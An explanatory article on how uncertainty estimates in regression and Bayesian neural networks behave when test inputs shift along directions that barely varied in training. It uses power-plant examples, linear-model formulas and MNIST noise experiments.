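# Evaluating uncertainty estimates under distribution shift along low-variance input directions

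## Input directions that barely vary in training data

A predictive machine-learning model learns from past examples to estimate a target quantity from measured inputs. Many models also return an uncertainty estimate, such as a range in which the target should lie. If one input hardly changed across the examples, they provide almost no evidence about its effect on the target. When that input does change, the training data therefore provide little support for either the prediction or its uncertainty estimate.

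A combined-cycle power plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive a steam turbine. Its operator might fit a model on records from a mild spring, when the air stayed near 15 °C, and then need to forecast electrical output for a heatwave at 38 °C. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) give nearly the same example in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, where a plant schedules its output for a heatwave hotter than any day in its operating record. Short records occur in practice. *The Influence of Ambient Weather Parameters on the Prediction*, a dissertation at the British University in Dubai, fits models of a real plant to a single month of data, in which air temperature ran from 25.29 to 36.5 °C and atmospheric pressure only from 0.99 to 1.01 bar.

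Pressure in that month is a low-variance direction, meaning a direction in input space along which the training examples hardly differ. Such a direction can be a single variable or a combination of several.

The step from mild spring to heatwave is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and target stays the same. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) writes the training distribution as p_train(x) · p(y|x) and the test distribution as p_test(x) · p(y|x). *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) distinguishes covariate shift from label shift, where the mix of target values changes, and from concept shift, where the relation between input and target changes too. The plant obeys the same physics at 38 °C as at 15 °C, so the heatwave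 is a covariate shift provided that the model receives air temperature as an input. Without that input, the same heatwave becomes a concept shift, because inputs identical to those of a spring day now come with a different output.

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) lists changes in temperature and illumination among the common causes of distribution shift. It also divides the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for instance from sensor noise, and would remain even with the right predictor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from shortcomings of the model, including poor coverage of the possible inputs by the training set, and better evidence can reduce it. The operator's doubt about the heatwave is mostly epistemic, so data from one hot week would reduce it considerably, although data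 from another mild spring would add almost nothing.

### Two origins

An analyst can find low-variance directions from the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs. The variance of the data along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal components, which are perpendicular to each other and ordered from most to least variance. Each component's eigenvalue equals the variance along it, so the low-variance directions are the last components, which have the smallest eigenvalues.

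Some input directions barely vary because a single variable stayed constant in the training data. A public dataset on naval propulsion, generated by a simulator of a frigate's gas turbine, originally had columns for the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor. Both columns were constant, so OpenML, a public archive of machine-learning datasets, removed them from its copy. Removing them is sensible, but a model without the temperature column gives the same prediction and the same uncertainty at any inlet temperature, unless the change in temperature also affects the other sensor readings. Similarly, in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image.

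The other origin is correlation, and it is easier to miss. Suppose that air temperature and the pressure of the steam leaving the turbine rise and fall together in the training records. The Dubai dissertation does report that the exhaust reading depends on the weather, though the correlation of 0.98 here is an invented one. With both variables rescaled to a variance of 1, the covariance matrix is:

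| | Air temperature | Exhaust pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 1 | 0.98 |
| Exhaust pressure | 0.98 | 1 |

The covariance matrix of the two variables has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02. The first corresponds to the direction (1, 1)/√2, in which both variables rise together, and the second to (1, −1)/√2, in which one rises as the other falls. Each variable has variance 1, but 99% of the total variance lies along their sum, and their difference is nearly constant.

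If the operator then installs a better condenser, there could be an hour when air temperature is one standard deviation above its mean and exhaust pressure is one below. Neither reading is unusual, so a check of each column against its training range would pass this point. Along the difference direction, however, the point lies √2 ≈ 1.41 from the mean, and the training data have a standard deviation of only √0.02 ≈ 0.14, so the point is ten standard deviations out.

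Izmailov and colleagues cover both origins with one condition, that some weighted sum of the inputs, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ, has the same value c₀ for every training example. All the examples then lie in a flat slice of the input space, and the data provide no evidence about what happens off that slice. A constant pixel is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

### Units and standardisation

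Whether an input direction has low variance depends on the units of measurement. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) contains 9,568 unnormalised hourly records from six years at one plant. Air temperature ranges from 1.81 to 37.11 °C and pressure from 992.89 to 1033.30 millibar, so the two columns span similar ranges of about 35 and 40 units. Converting pressure to bar, as the Dubai dissertation does, reduces its range to 0.04 units and its variance by a factor of a million. This change of units alone makes pressure dominate the last principal component.

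The usual remedy is to standardise each variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Every variable then has a variance of 1, so a nearly constant variable no longer shows up as a low-variance direction. A variable that never changed can't be standardised this way because its standard deviation is zero. Standardising also doesn't change the correlations between variables, which can still produce low-variance directions. The matrix above is already standardised and still has an eigenvalue of 0.02.

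Standardising the inputs does not supply the evidence missing from the training data. If air temperature in a mild spring had a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a day at 38 °C is 46 standard deviations from the mean. Dividing by the small training spread produces a large test displacement, which affects the stated uncertainty of even a linear model. It may also magnify sensor noise, since noise can account for much of the variation in a column that barely varies.

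### Why a held-out test does not help

Developers commonly check a model by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest and scoring the model on the held-out part. Both parts therefore have the same narrow spread along every low-variance direction.

For the correlated pair, held-out error barely distinguishes models that use the two inputs differently. Suppose one model predicts the average of the two standardised inputs, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and another predicts x₁ alone. Their predictions differ by (x₁ − x₂)/2, which has a variance of 0.01 on data like the training set. If the average is the truth, the model that uses x₁ alone has a mean squared error only 0.01 higher on held-out data, and moderate noise in the target will hide that difference in a small sample. After the condenser change, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the two models predict 0 and 1, so the gap in squared error is 1,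 a hundred times as large.

Lawal and colleagues criticize most comparisons of uncertainty methods for regression (the prediction of a continuous quantity) for relying on random splits, which measure reliability only where training and test data are interchangeable.

### Three kinds of shift test

A shift test scores the model on inputs deliberately chosen to differ from the training data. Researchers build these tests in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

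Izmailov and colleagues compute the principal components of the MNIST training images, add Gaussian noise to the test images along the 50 components with the lowest variance, and measure accuracy. For comparison, they also add noise along the 50 components with the highest variance. Of the three kinds of test, only this one isolates low-variance directions exactly, because it shifts the inputs away from the training data only along those directions.

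The noise test assumes that the perturbed direction is irrelevant, meaning that the true target does not change along it. The experimenter keeps the original labels, which is correct here because a speckle in the corner does not turn a 3 into an 8. A model that ignores the speckle without raising its uncertainty should therefore score well. Air temperature in the mild spring was just as constant as those pixels, so the training inputs look alike in the two cases, but temperature affects the target, and a power-plant model that ignores it will be wrong in the heatwave.

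Splitting a dataset on one physical variable does not confine the shift to one input direction, but it does provide measured targets for the test. Lawal and colleagues train on the coolest 75% of hours in the UCI power-plant data and test on the hottest 25%, with a random split for comparison. This lets them check the intervals against measured power output. However, temperature varied widely in the training hours, so it was not a low-variance direction. The split instead tests extrapolation beyond a well-covered range, and other variables that change with temperature also shift.

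Naturally shifted data come from the field, where researchers don't control which inputs change. Lawal and colleagues also use hourly readings from a low-cost air-quality sensor that stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian city road. They train on data from before 1 December 2004 and test on later data. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter points fell outside the training range, but checking inputs one at a time would miss points that break the correlations between them. Winter conditions and an ageing sensor also changed the relation between the readings and the carbon monoxide in the air, so the test mixes concept shift with covariate shift. Diet and colleagues study weather shifts too, using street images taken in real bad weather and others with simulated rain and fog.

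Splits and field data thus provide related evidence on low-variance directions, but neither isolates them. An analyst can partly address this by projecting the shifted inputs onto the principal components of the training data and measuring how much of the shift falls on the lowest-variance components. The noise test cannot replace field data either. Diet and colleagues cite earlier work on classification models that found little to no correlation between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones.

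### Measures of uncertainty, and how they come apart

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the probability the model gave to the observed value, and lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), which penalizes both a needlessly large σ and an error that is large relative to σ. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) caution in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* that it can put too much weight on the tails.

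Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so 50% intervals contain half of the targets and 90% intervals contain nine tenths. For regression, van der Lende and colleagues average the gap between the stated level and the actual share over a grid of levels. This measure is not a proper scoring rule, and a model that predicts the plant's long-run distribution of output for every hour would pass the test without distinguishing one hour from another.

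Coverage is the share of true targets that fall inside the stated intervals at one level, usually 95%. Interval width is the average distance between the two ends of an interval, often divided by the range of the target. The two measures should be considered together, because an infinitely wide interval always contains the target.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

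Three hypothetical models of the power plant show how much these measures can disagree. All three make the same predictions and differ only in the σ they output. In mild hours their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 MW, and in every heatwave hour they are wrong by 20 MW.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ in mild hours (MW) | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| σ in hot hours (MW) | 4.1 | 20 | 20 |
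| AUROC for hot hours | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Width of 95% interval, hot hours (MW) | 16.1 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 95% coverage, hot hours | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average NLL, mild hours | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Average NLL, hot hours | 14.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Model A's σ is always slightly higher in hot hours, so it detects the heatwave perfectly, but its intervals miss the true value in every one of those hours. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a rise of 0.1 MW counts as much as a rise of 16 MW. Lawal and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in deep ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks. The ensembles' intervals widened where the errors grew, but not enough. Model B's intervals contain the true value in every hot hour, but its σ does not distinguish hot hours from others, and its intervals are too wide all spring.

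Model C has the best results in the table, but it is still not calibrated in the hot hours. Its 50% intervals extend 13.5 MW either side of the prediction and contain none of the hot-hour targets. Its 95% intervals are wider than the full 75.5 MW range of output in the six-year UCI record, so an operator can learn little from them except that the forecast is unreliable.

Averages over a whole test set can completely hide the problem. If 2% of hours are hot and a model's intervals miss the true value in all of them, 97% coverage in the remaining hours still gives 95% coverage overall. NLL has a different weakness as evidence about uncertainty, because it depends on both the quality of the prediction and the quality of σ. A model can have a better NLL than another under shift merely because its prediction errors are smaller, even if its σ does not respond to the shift.

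## A linear model with one nearly constant input

Linear regression is the simplest model with an exact formula for how a low-variance direction affects the stated uncertainty. The model predicts the target as a weighted sum, w·x, where x is the vector of inputs and w holds one coefficient per input. The aleatoric uncertainty comes from normal noise with variance σ², and the epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing w.

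Bayesian linear regression represents that ignorance as a probability distribution over w. Before any data arrive, each coefficient has an independent normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The training data turn the prior into a posterior distribution, which is narrower wherever the data are informative.

### The variance formula

Subtracting the training mean from each input and from the target removes the need for an intercept and shortens the derivation. Without this step, the coefficient of a nearly constant input is almost indistinguishable from the intercept. For example, an air temperature fixed at 15 °C, with coefficient w, adds the same 15w to every prediction, as an intercept would. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make this point about a classifier with two inputs, one of which hardly varies.

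Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example. The precision of the posterior (the inverse of its covariance matrix) is the precision of the prior plus a contribution from the data, a standard result that Izmailov and colleagues include in an appendix on linear models. With the prior above, the posterior precision is I/τ² + XᵀX/σ², where I is the identity matrix.

For n centred examples, XᵀX equals nΣ, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are therefore the principal components v₁, v₂, …, with eigenvalues nλ₁, nλ₂, …, where λᵢ is the training variance along component i. Using the components as axes makes both terms of the sum diagonal, so each component can be treated separately, and the coefficient along component i has posterior variance 1/(1/τ² + nλᵢ/σ²).

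A prediction at a test input x adds up these coefficients, each multiplied by vᵢ·x, the position of x along the component. Since the coefficients are independent in the posterior, their variances add:

epistemic variance at x = Σᵢ (vᵢ·x)² / (1/τ² + nλᵢ/σ²)

The numerator is the squared distance of the test input from the training mean along one component, so doubling that distance quadruples the component's contribution. In the denominator, 1/τ² is the information in the prior, and nλᵢ/σ² is the information in the data. The data term grows with the number of examples and their spread, and shrinks with noise. An input with a hundredth of the standard deviation needs 10,000 times as many examples to provide the same information.

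If the data term is much larger than the prior term, the contribution is close to σ²(vᵢ·x)²/(nλᵢ) and the prior hardly matters. If the data term is much smaller, the contribution is close to τ²(vᵢ·x)², the value the analyst assumed before seeing any data. The two terms are equal when λᵢ = σ²/(nτ²).

### Two inputs with very different spreads

Consider a model with 100 training examples, σ = τ = 1 and two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ with a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.01. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. Each column of the table shows a test point that is 3 units from the training mean along one input and at the training mean of the other.

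| | Shift along x₁ | Shift along x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Training variance λ | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Information from the data, nλ/σ² | 100 | 0.01 |
| Information from the prior, 1/τ² | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior standard deviation of the coefficient | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Epistemic variance at a shift of 3 | 0.09 | 8.9 |
| Standard deviation of the prediction, with noise | 1.04 | 3.15 |

With 100 examples, the prior and the data are equally informative about the coefficient of an input with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of x₂ is 0.01, so the training data reduce the variance of its coefficient by only 1%. The epistemic variance is therefore 8.9, close to the 9 that the prior alone would give.

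The prediction hardly changes along x₂ because the prior shrinks the posterior mean of the coefficient to about 1% of the least-squares estimate. Izmailov and colleagues note that in a linear model, averaging over the posterior gives the same prediction as the MAP solution, the single most probable set of coefficients. A shift off the training data along x₂ therefore widens the Bayesian interval but hardly moves its centre, while the MAP solution gives the same prediction with no epistemic uncertainty. In non-linear Bayesian neural networks, the two predictions aren't guaranteed to match, and a shift can also change the average prediction.

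The formula also applies to correlated inputs. In the previous section, air temperature and exhaust pressure had component variances of 1.98 and 0.02. With the same n, σ and τ, an hour with both readings one standard deviation above their means has an epistemic variance of 2/(1 + 198), or 0.01. If one reading is a standard deviation above its mean and the other a standard deviation below, the variance is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67, even though both points are the same Euclidean distance from the training mean.

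### Leverage in classical regression

Statisticians have long used a version of this formula without a prior. The variance of a least-squares prediction is σ²h, where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x is the leverage of the test input x. The Bayesian formula reduces to σ²h as τ grows without limit, because the 1/τ² term vanishes. In *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) decompose leverage into principal components and find that it is large for points that are far from the mean and lie mostly along low-variance components.

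In the two-input example, leverage is 0.09 for the shift along x₁ and 900 for the shift along x₂. The average leverage of the training points is 0.02, which is the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples. The prior reduces the epistemic variance along x₂ from 900 to 8.9. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that coefficients are typically about 1 in size.

*A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity* (Tsao, 2018) computes this variance for a real dataset with 13 observations of the heat that cement gives off. The four ingredients form two strongly correlated pairs. Two test points lie outside the region covered by the data. The estimated variance of the prediction is about 5.3 at the point that follows the usual pattern within each pair and about 1,689 at the point that breaks it, even though the second point is closer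 to the training mean in standardised units. Nearly all of the larger variance comes from the component with the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, about 0.0016.

Tsao also compares the estimated variances with actual errors at three test points, using 1,000 simulated sets of target values. The average estimated variances were 0.72, 1.38 and 9.21, and the mean squared errors were 0.78, 1.42 and 9.91. The point with the highest values breaks the correlations. Because the simulated targets were linear in the inputs, the agreement is good evidence that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but it is no evidence about targets that curve outside the training range.

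Leverage can also flag extrapolation. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) describes a rule, which it attributes to Cook's work on regression, that counts a test input as extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the highest leverage in the training data.

Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) build the same threshold into a statistics program in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*. They fit a least-squares model of diabetes progression to ten patient variables and used the program to search for the inputs with the highest predicted value. The search ended at a point with a leverage of 8.62, although no training point had a leverage above 0.18.

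That point combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because total cholesterol includes LDL. Some directions have low variance because physical constraints prevent variation along them, and a test input far out along one of these probably contains a measurement error. Others, such as air temperature in a mild spring, have low variance only because of when someone collected the data. A test input far out along either kind of direction has high leverage.

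### Units and the prior

Changing the units of an input does not affect a least-squares prediction or its leverage, because the coefficient changes to compensate. With a prior on the coefficients, the units can affect both. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives the same predictions as the Bayesian model here, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes ridge regression's dependence on the scaling of the inputs as an obvious problem.

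Suppose the analyst standardises x₂ by dividing it by 0.01 and keeps the prior variance of 1. The training variance becomes 1 and the shift of 3 becomes 300. The epistemic variance is now 300²/(1 + 100), or about 891. This is a hundred times as large as before, even though the training records, the physical shift and the line of code that sets the prior are the same.

Standardising the input changes only the meaning of the prior. A coefficient of 1 on the standardised input is a coefficient of 100 per original unit, so an analyst who expected effects of about 1 per unit now expects effects of about 100. Preprocessing is therefore a hidden assumption about an effect about which the training data contain little information.

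The power plant shows how arbitrary this assumption can be. Suppose the prior allows output to change by about 4 MW per training standard deviation of air temperature. That is 8 MW per degree if the records come from a mild spring with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, but 0.5 MW per degree if they come from a full year with a standard deviation of 8 °C. The assumed effect of temperature on the same turbine differs by a factor of 16.

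Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for neural networks that makes the opposite assumption. It gives the first-layer weights along each principal component a variance of αλᵢ + ε, where α sets the scale and ε is a small constant, so directions that barely varied get weights close to zero. Applied to the two-input example with α = 1 and a negligible ε, it gives x₂ almost no effect:

| Prior for the coefficient of x₂ | Prior standard deviation, per original unit | Epistemic variance at a shift of 3 |
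|---|---|---|
| Variance matched to the training variance | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Unit prior, original units | 1 | 8.9 |
| Unit prior, standardised input | 100 | 891 |

Estimating the prior variance from the data doesn't solve this problem. *Fast Marginal Likelihood Estimation of the Ridge Parameter(s) in Ridge Regression* (2014) covers methods that choose the strength of the prior by how probable it makes the training targets. If both inputs share one prior variance, x₁ largely determines it, and using it for x₂ assumes that x₂ has effects of a similar size. If x₂ gets its own prior variance, the only evidence about that variance is a single least-squares estimate with a standard error of 10. Raising the prior standard deviation from 0 to 5 increases the expected spread of that estimate only from 10 to 11.2, which is too small a difference to detect from one estimate.

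### How many held-out points would reveal the effect

Suppose the true coefficient of x₂ is 5, and one model uses this value while another uses 0. Both have the correct coefficient for x₁ and the correct noise variance. On held-out data, their predictions differ by 5x₂, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean squared error is 1 for the correct model and 1.0025 for the other.

The average difference in negative log-likelihood is half the squared difference in predictions divided by the noise variance, or 0.0025/2 = 0.00125 nats per point (a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms). Noise in the target makes this difference vary from point to point with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Over N points, the total difference averages 0.00125N, with a standard error of 0.05√N. The average total equals two standard errors when √N = 80, or N = 6,400 held-out points.

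An analyst who estimated the coefficient directly, instead of comparing two models' scores, would need about 1,600 points to distinguish 5 from 0 at two standard errors, which is still 16 times the size of the training set. At a shift of 3, the two models' predictions differ by 15 units.

Held-out data are just as uninformative about which prior to choose. For a typical held-out point, the standard deviation of the prediction is 1.005 with the unit prior in original units and 1.010 after standardising. The intervals differ in width by about 0.5%, so both models would pass or fail a calibration check together. After the shift along x₂, one interval is more than nine times as wide as the other.

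### Relevant and irrelevant directions

The formula for the epistemic variance contains no target values, so when the noise variance is known, the stated uncertainty along x₂ is the same whether x₂ affects the target strongly or not at all. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) points out that leverage has the same limitation, since it ignores the relation between the inputs and the response.

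The next table compares three models at a shift of 3 along x₂, when the true coefficient is 0 and when it is 2. The errors include noise in the target. All figures are averages over repeated training sets, calculated from the same formulas.

| | Unit prior, original units | Unit prior, standardised | x₂ dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard deviation | 3.1 | 29.9 | 1.0 |
| Typical error, true coefficient 0 | 1.0 | 29.7 | 1.0 |
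| Typical error, true coefficient 2 | 6.0 | 29.7 | 6.1 |
| 95% coverage, true coefficient 0 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% coverage, true coefficient 2 | 59% | 95% | 0% |
| Average NLL, true coefficient 0 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Average NLL, true coefficient 2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 19.4 |

If the true coefficient is 0, the predictions of the model in original units are as accurate as before, but its intervals are about three times as wide as they need to be. The model without x₂ has the best score because it correctly ignores that input.

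If the true coefficient is 2, the target moves by 6, but the prediction of the Bayesian model in original units hardly changes. Its error of about 6 is 1.9 predictive standard deviations, which is large but plausible. The model that dropped x₂ is also off by about 6, but its predictive standard deviation is 1, so its intervals almost never contain the target. The Bayesian model's only real advantage is its wider intervals, and whether they are wide enough depends on the prior. If the true coefficient were 5, its error would be 4.7 predictive standard deviations.

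The standardised model has correct coverage in both worlds, but only because its intervals are wide enough to allow for the large errors it creates. Its weak prior barely changes the least-squares estimate, which has a standard error of 10 and is mostly noise. Multiplying that estimate by a shift of 3 gives predictions that are typically wrong by about 30, even when x₂ has no effect. The intervals therefore extend 58.5 units either side of the prediction.

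Ridge regression was meant to solve this problem. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the method as accepting a small bias in return for a potentially large reduction in variance. *Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) explains that ridge regression shrinks the coefficients of low-variance components the most. Here it removes 99% of the effect of x₂. The resulting bias is tiny on data like the training set, but a shift of 3 in x₂ causes an error of nearly 6.

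The training data can hardly distinguish a coefficient of 0 from a coefficient of 2. On average, the true coefficient's log-likelihood is higher by 0.0002 nats per example, or 0.02 nats over all 100 examples, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02.

Statisticians have argued for decades about the related question of whether it is safe to discard low-variance components before fitting a regression. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, recounts both sides. Mosteller and Tukey accepted in 1977 that a malicious person could invent a target to defeat the method, but they trusted nature to be "tricky, but not downright mean." Cox had written in 1968 that there is no logical reason why the target should not depend closely on the least important component. Cook cites later work with examples in which the last few components carried important information. van der Veen (2023), in *A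 note on the variance in principal component regression*, adds that omitting such components can increase the variance of the estimates, although the usual reason for omitting them is to reduce it.

Experience with ordinary datasets may make the optimistic view look safer than it is. *Rejoinder* (2007), a reply to the discussion of Cook's lecture, gives a formula for the squared correlation between the target and the leading component. The numerator is the squared coefficient times the component's variance, so a component with high variance tends to correlate well with the target. If the true coefficients are 1 on x₁ and 5 on x₂, the same reasoning gives squared correlations with the target of about 0.5 for x₁ and 0.001 for x₂. An analyst who screened inputs by correlation would discard x₂, even though it has the larger effect per unit.

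Mosteller and Tukey's trust in nature is also harder to extend to environmental variables, because the months in which an operator kept records don't affect how a turbine responds to heat. We have at least some reason to expect the corner pixels of MNIST to be irrelevant, since the digits sit in the middle of the image. Both judgements come from knowledge of the subject, not from the training inputs.

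Without such knowledge, a labelled example at the shifted input is far more useful than additional examples from the training distribution. Information about a coefficient grows with the square of the input's distance from its mean, so one example at x₂ = 3 provides as much information as 90,000 examples with the training spread of 0.01. It would reduce the epistemic variance at that point from 8.9 to 0.9. This calculation assumes that the effect is linear from 0.01 to 3, which a single example can't test.

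## Bayesian neural networks tested with noise along low-variance image components

In the linear model, a shift along a direction missing from the training data widens the Bayesian interval but barely moves its centre. In a neural network the centre can move too. Izmailov and colleagues showed this by adding noise to images along directions in which the training images hardly differ. Bayesian averaging, which should help with unfamiliar inputs, gave less accurate predictions than ordinary training.

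Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function, here ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's outputs, and a final step converts the last layer's outputs into class probabilities. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over all the weights and averages the class probabilities over the posterior. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, approximates the MAP solution instead.

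### Pixels that are always black

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, and many near the border are black (intensity zero) in every training image. A weight that connects one of these pixels to a first-layer neuron is always multiplied by zero during training, so its value doesn't affect the training predictions. The likelihood, the probability the model gives to the training labels, therefore doesn't depend on that weight. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, no matter how many images the training set contains.

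If the likelihood is flat in a pixel's weights, their posterior density peaks where the prior density does, which is at zero for the usual normal prior. The MAP network therefore multiplies the pixel by zero, so a speckle there has no effect. Each network sampled from the posterior instead multiplies the speckle by random weights.

Even small random weights can matter. For the fully connected MNIST network, Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight. In a separate test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to whole images. If noise at that level fell on 50 black pixels, the input to each first-layer neuron would vary across sampled networks with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √50 ≈ 2.1, whereas the noise would add nothing to these inputs in the MAP network.

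### Any constant combination of inputs

Proposition 2 in the paper covers every linear combination of inputs that is constant in training, not only black pixels. As in the first section, such a combination has the form c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀, with the constants scaled so that the squares of c₀ to cₘ add up to 1. If the first-layer weights and biases have independent N(0, α²) priors, then for a neuron with weights w₁, …, wₘ and bias b, the posterior of c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ − c₀b is N(0, α²), the same as its prior. The MAP solution sets this expression to zero.

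The proof turns the constant combination into a black pixel by rotating the axes:

1. Append an extra input that always equals 1, so that the bias becomes its weight. Every training input is now perpendicular to the vector (c₁, …, cₘ, −c₀).
2. Choose new perpendicular axes with this vector as the first, and express both inputs and weights in them. Rotation preserves every weighted sum, so the network's predictions stay the same.
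3. The prior stays the same too, because independent normal distributions with equal variances have no preferred direction.
4. In the new coordinates, the first input is zero in every training example, and the argument about black pixels applies.

The proposition applies only when the combination is exactly constant, and a direction with tiny variance still provides some information. In the linear model of the previous section, with 60,000 examples (the size of the MNIST training set), σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the data and the prior are equally informative when the training data have a standard deviation of about 0.04 along the direction. This is only a rough guide for a classifier, so Izmailov and colleagues checked the sampled networks directly by projecting their first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images. Along components with little or no variance, the weights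 followed the prior almost exactly.

Convolutional networks need a separate argument because a convolutional filter slides a small window of weights across the image. Each weight is applied to many different pixels, so a black corner alone doesn't leave any weight undetermined. Proposition 3 extends the same reasoning to patches. If some weighted sum of the pixels in a patch has the same value in every patch of every training image, the posterior over the filter weights equals the prior along that combination.

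The relevant low-variance directions therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data. Moving a digit sideways changes many pixels but creates hardly any new kinds of patch, and the Bayesian convolutional network was very robust to this shift. Gaussian noise changes patches in every direction, including directions in which the training patches did not vary. The argument extends to deeper layers, where a neuron that outputs zero for every training image acts like a black pixel for the next layer.

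### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Testing these predictions requires samples from the posterior itself, since an approximation that takes less compute might behave differently. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces samples by simulating a particle moving over a landscape. The particle's position is the full set of weights, and the landscape's height is the negative log posterior density, so probable weights lie in valleys. At each iteration, the algorithm gives the particle a random momentum, follows its path in many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. It then accepts or rejects the proposal in a way that corrects for the error of the finite steps.

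Every small step requires computing a gradient over the whole training set. For most runs of the fully connected network, Izmailov and colleagues took 10,000 steps per sample and ran 100 iterations, discarding the first 10. That is about a million passes through the training data for one Bayesian network, so they kept the architecture small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

### The noise experiment

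The central experiment is the noise test on MNIST images described in the first section. The Bayesian and MAP networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 highest-variance components. The MAP network was also very robust to noise along the 50 lowest-variance components, but the Bayesian network was not.

The paper plots these results as accuracy curves. It also gives numbers for the same kind of network with noise on every pixel, which indicate the scale of the problem. The MAP network's accuracy fell from 98.5% on clean digits to 70.6%, and the Bayesian network's fell from 98.2% to 43.2%, drops that could not have been predicted from the clean accuracy alone.

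The two arms differ only in which components receive the noise, so the experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism, though mainly in an extreme case. The MNIST training images do not span all 784 pixel dimensions, so at least some of the lowest components have exactly zero variance. An input with small but nonzero variance, such as an air temperature that varied by half a degree, would provide some information to constrain the posterior.

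Averaging over more samples does not solve the problem. When Izmailov and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 to 1,200, accuracy on noise that flips isolated pixels rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, but on brightened digits accuracy was 23.7% with 10 samples and 23.4% with 1,200.

### Why the random weights do not cancel

In linear regression, the random weights' effects average out because the weights have a mean of zero, so only the interval widened.

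ReLU breaks the symmetry of the noise because it keeps the upward changes and cuts off many of the downward ones. Suppose that for some image one neuron receives an input of −1 and outputs 0, while another receives +1 and outputs 1. If we add random noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2.1 to each input, as in the example above, the average output of the first neuron rises to 0.44 and that of the second to 1.44. Neurons that should be off for this image are now partly on, and the later layers receive a pattern that did not occur in training.

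A linear classifier is an intermediate case. With two classes, its score might be 3 in favour of the correct class, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. If a shift adds a random amount to the score, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the averaged probability falls to about 62%, but the classifier still predicts the correct class. It becomes less confident without losing accuracy, which is close to what one would want from a Bayesian model, whereas the non-linear network can lose both accuracy and confidence.

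An appendix to the paper describes the limit of a very large shift. As the intensity of a formerly black pixel grows, its contribution overwhelms that of the rest of the image, until the class that a sampled network predicts depends only on that network's weights.

### Corrupted photographs

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), an earlier paper from an overlapping team that ran HMC on modern architectures, reports results for a Bayesian version of ResNet-20, a larger convolutional network. The test data came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as blur, noise and pixelation at five levels of intensity. At the highest level of pixelation, the Bayesian network classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP solution. On clean images,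 the Bayesian network was more accurate by over five percentage points.

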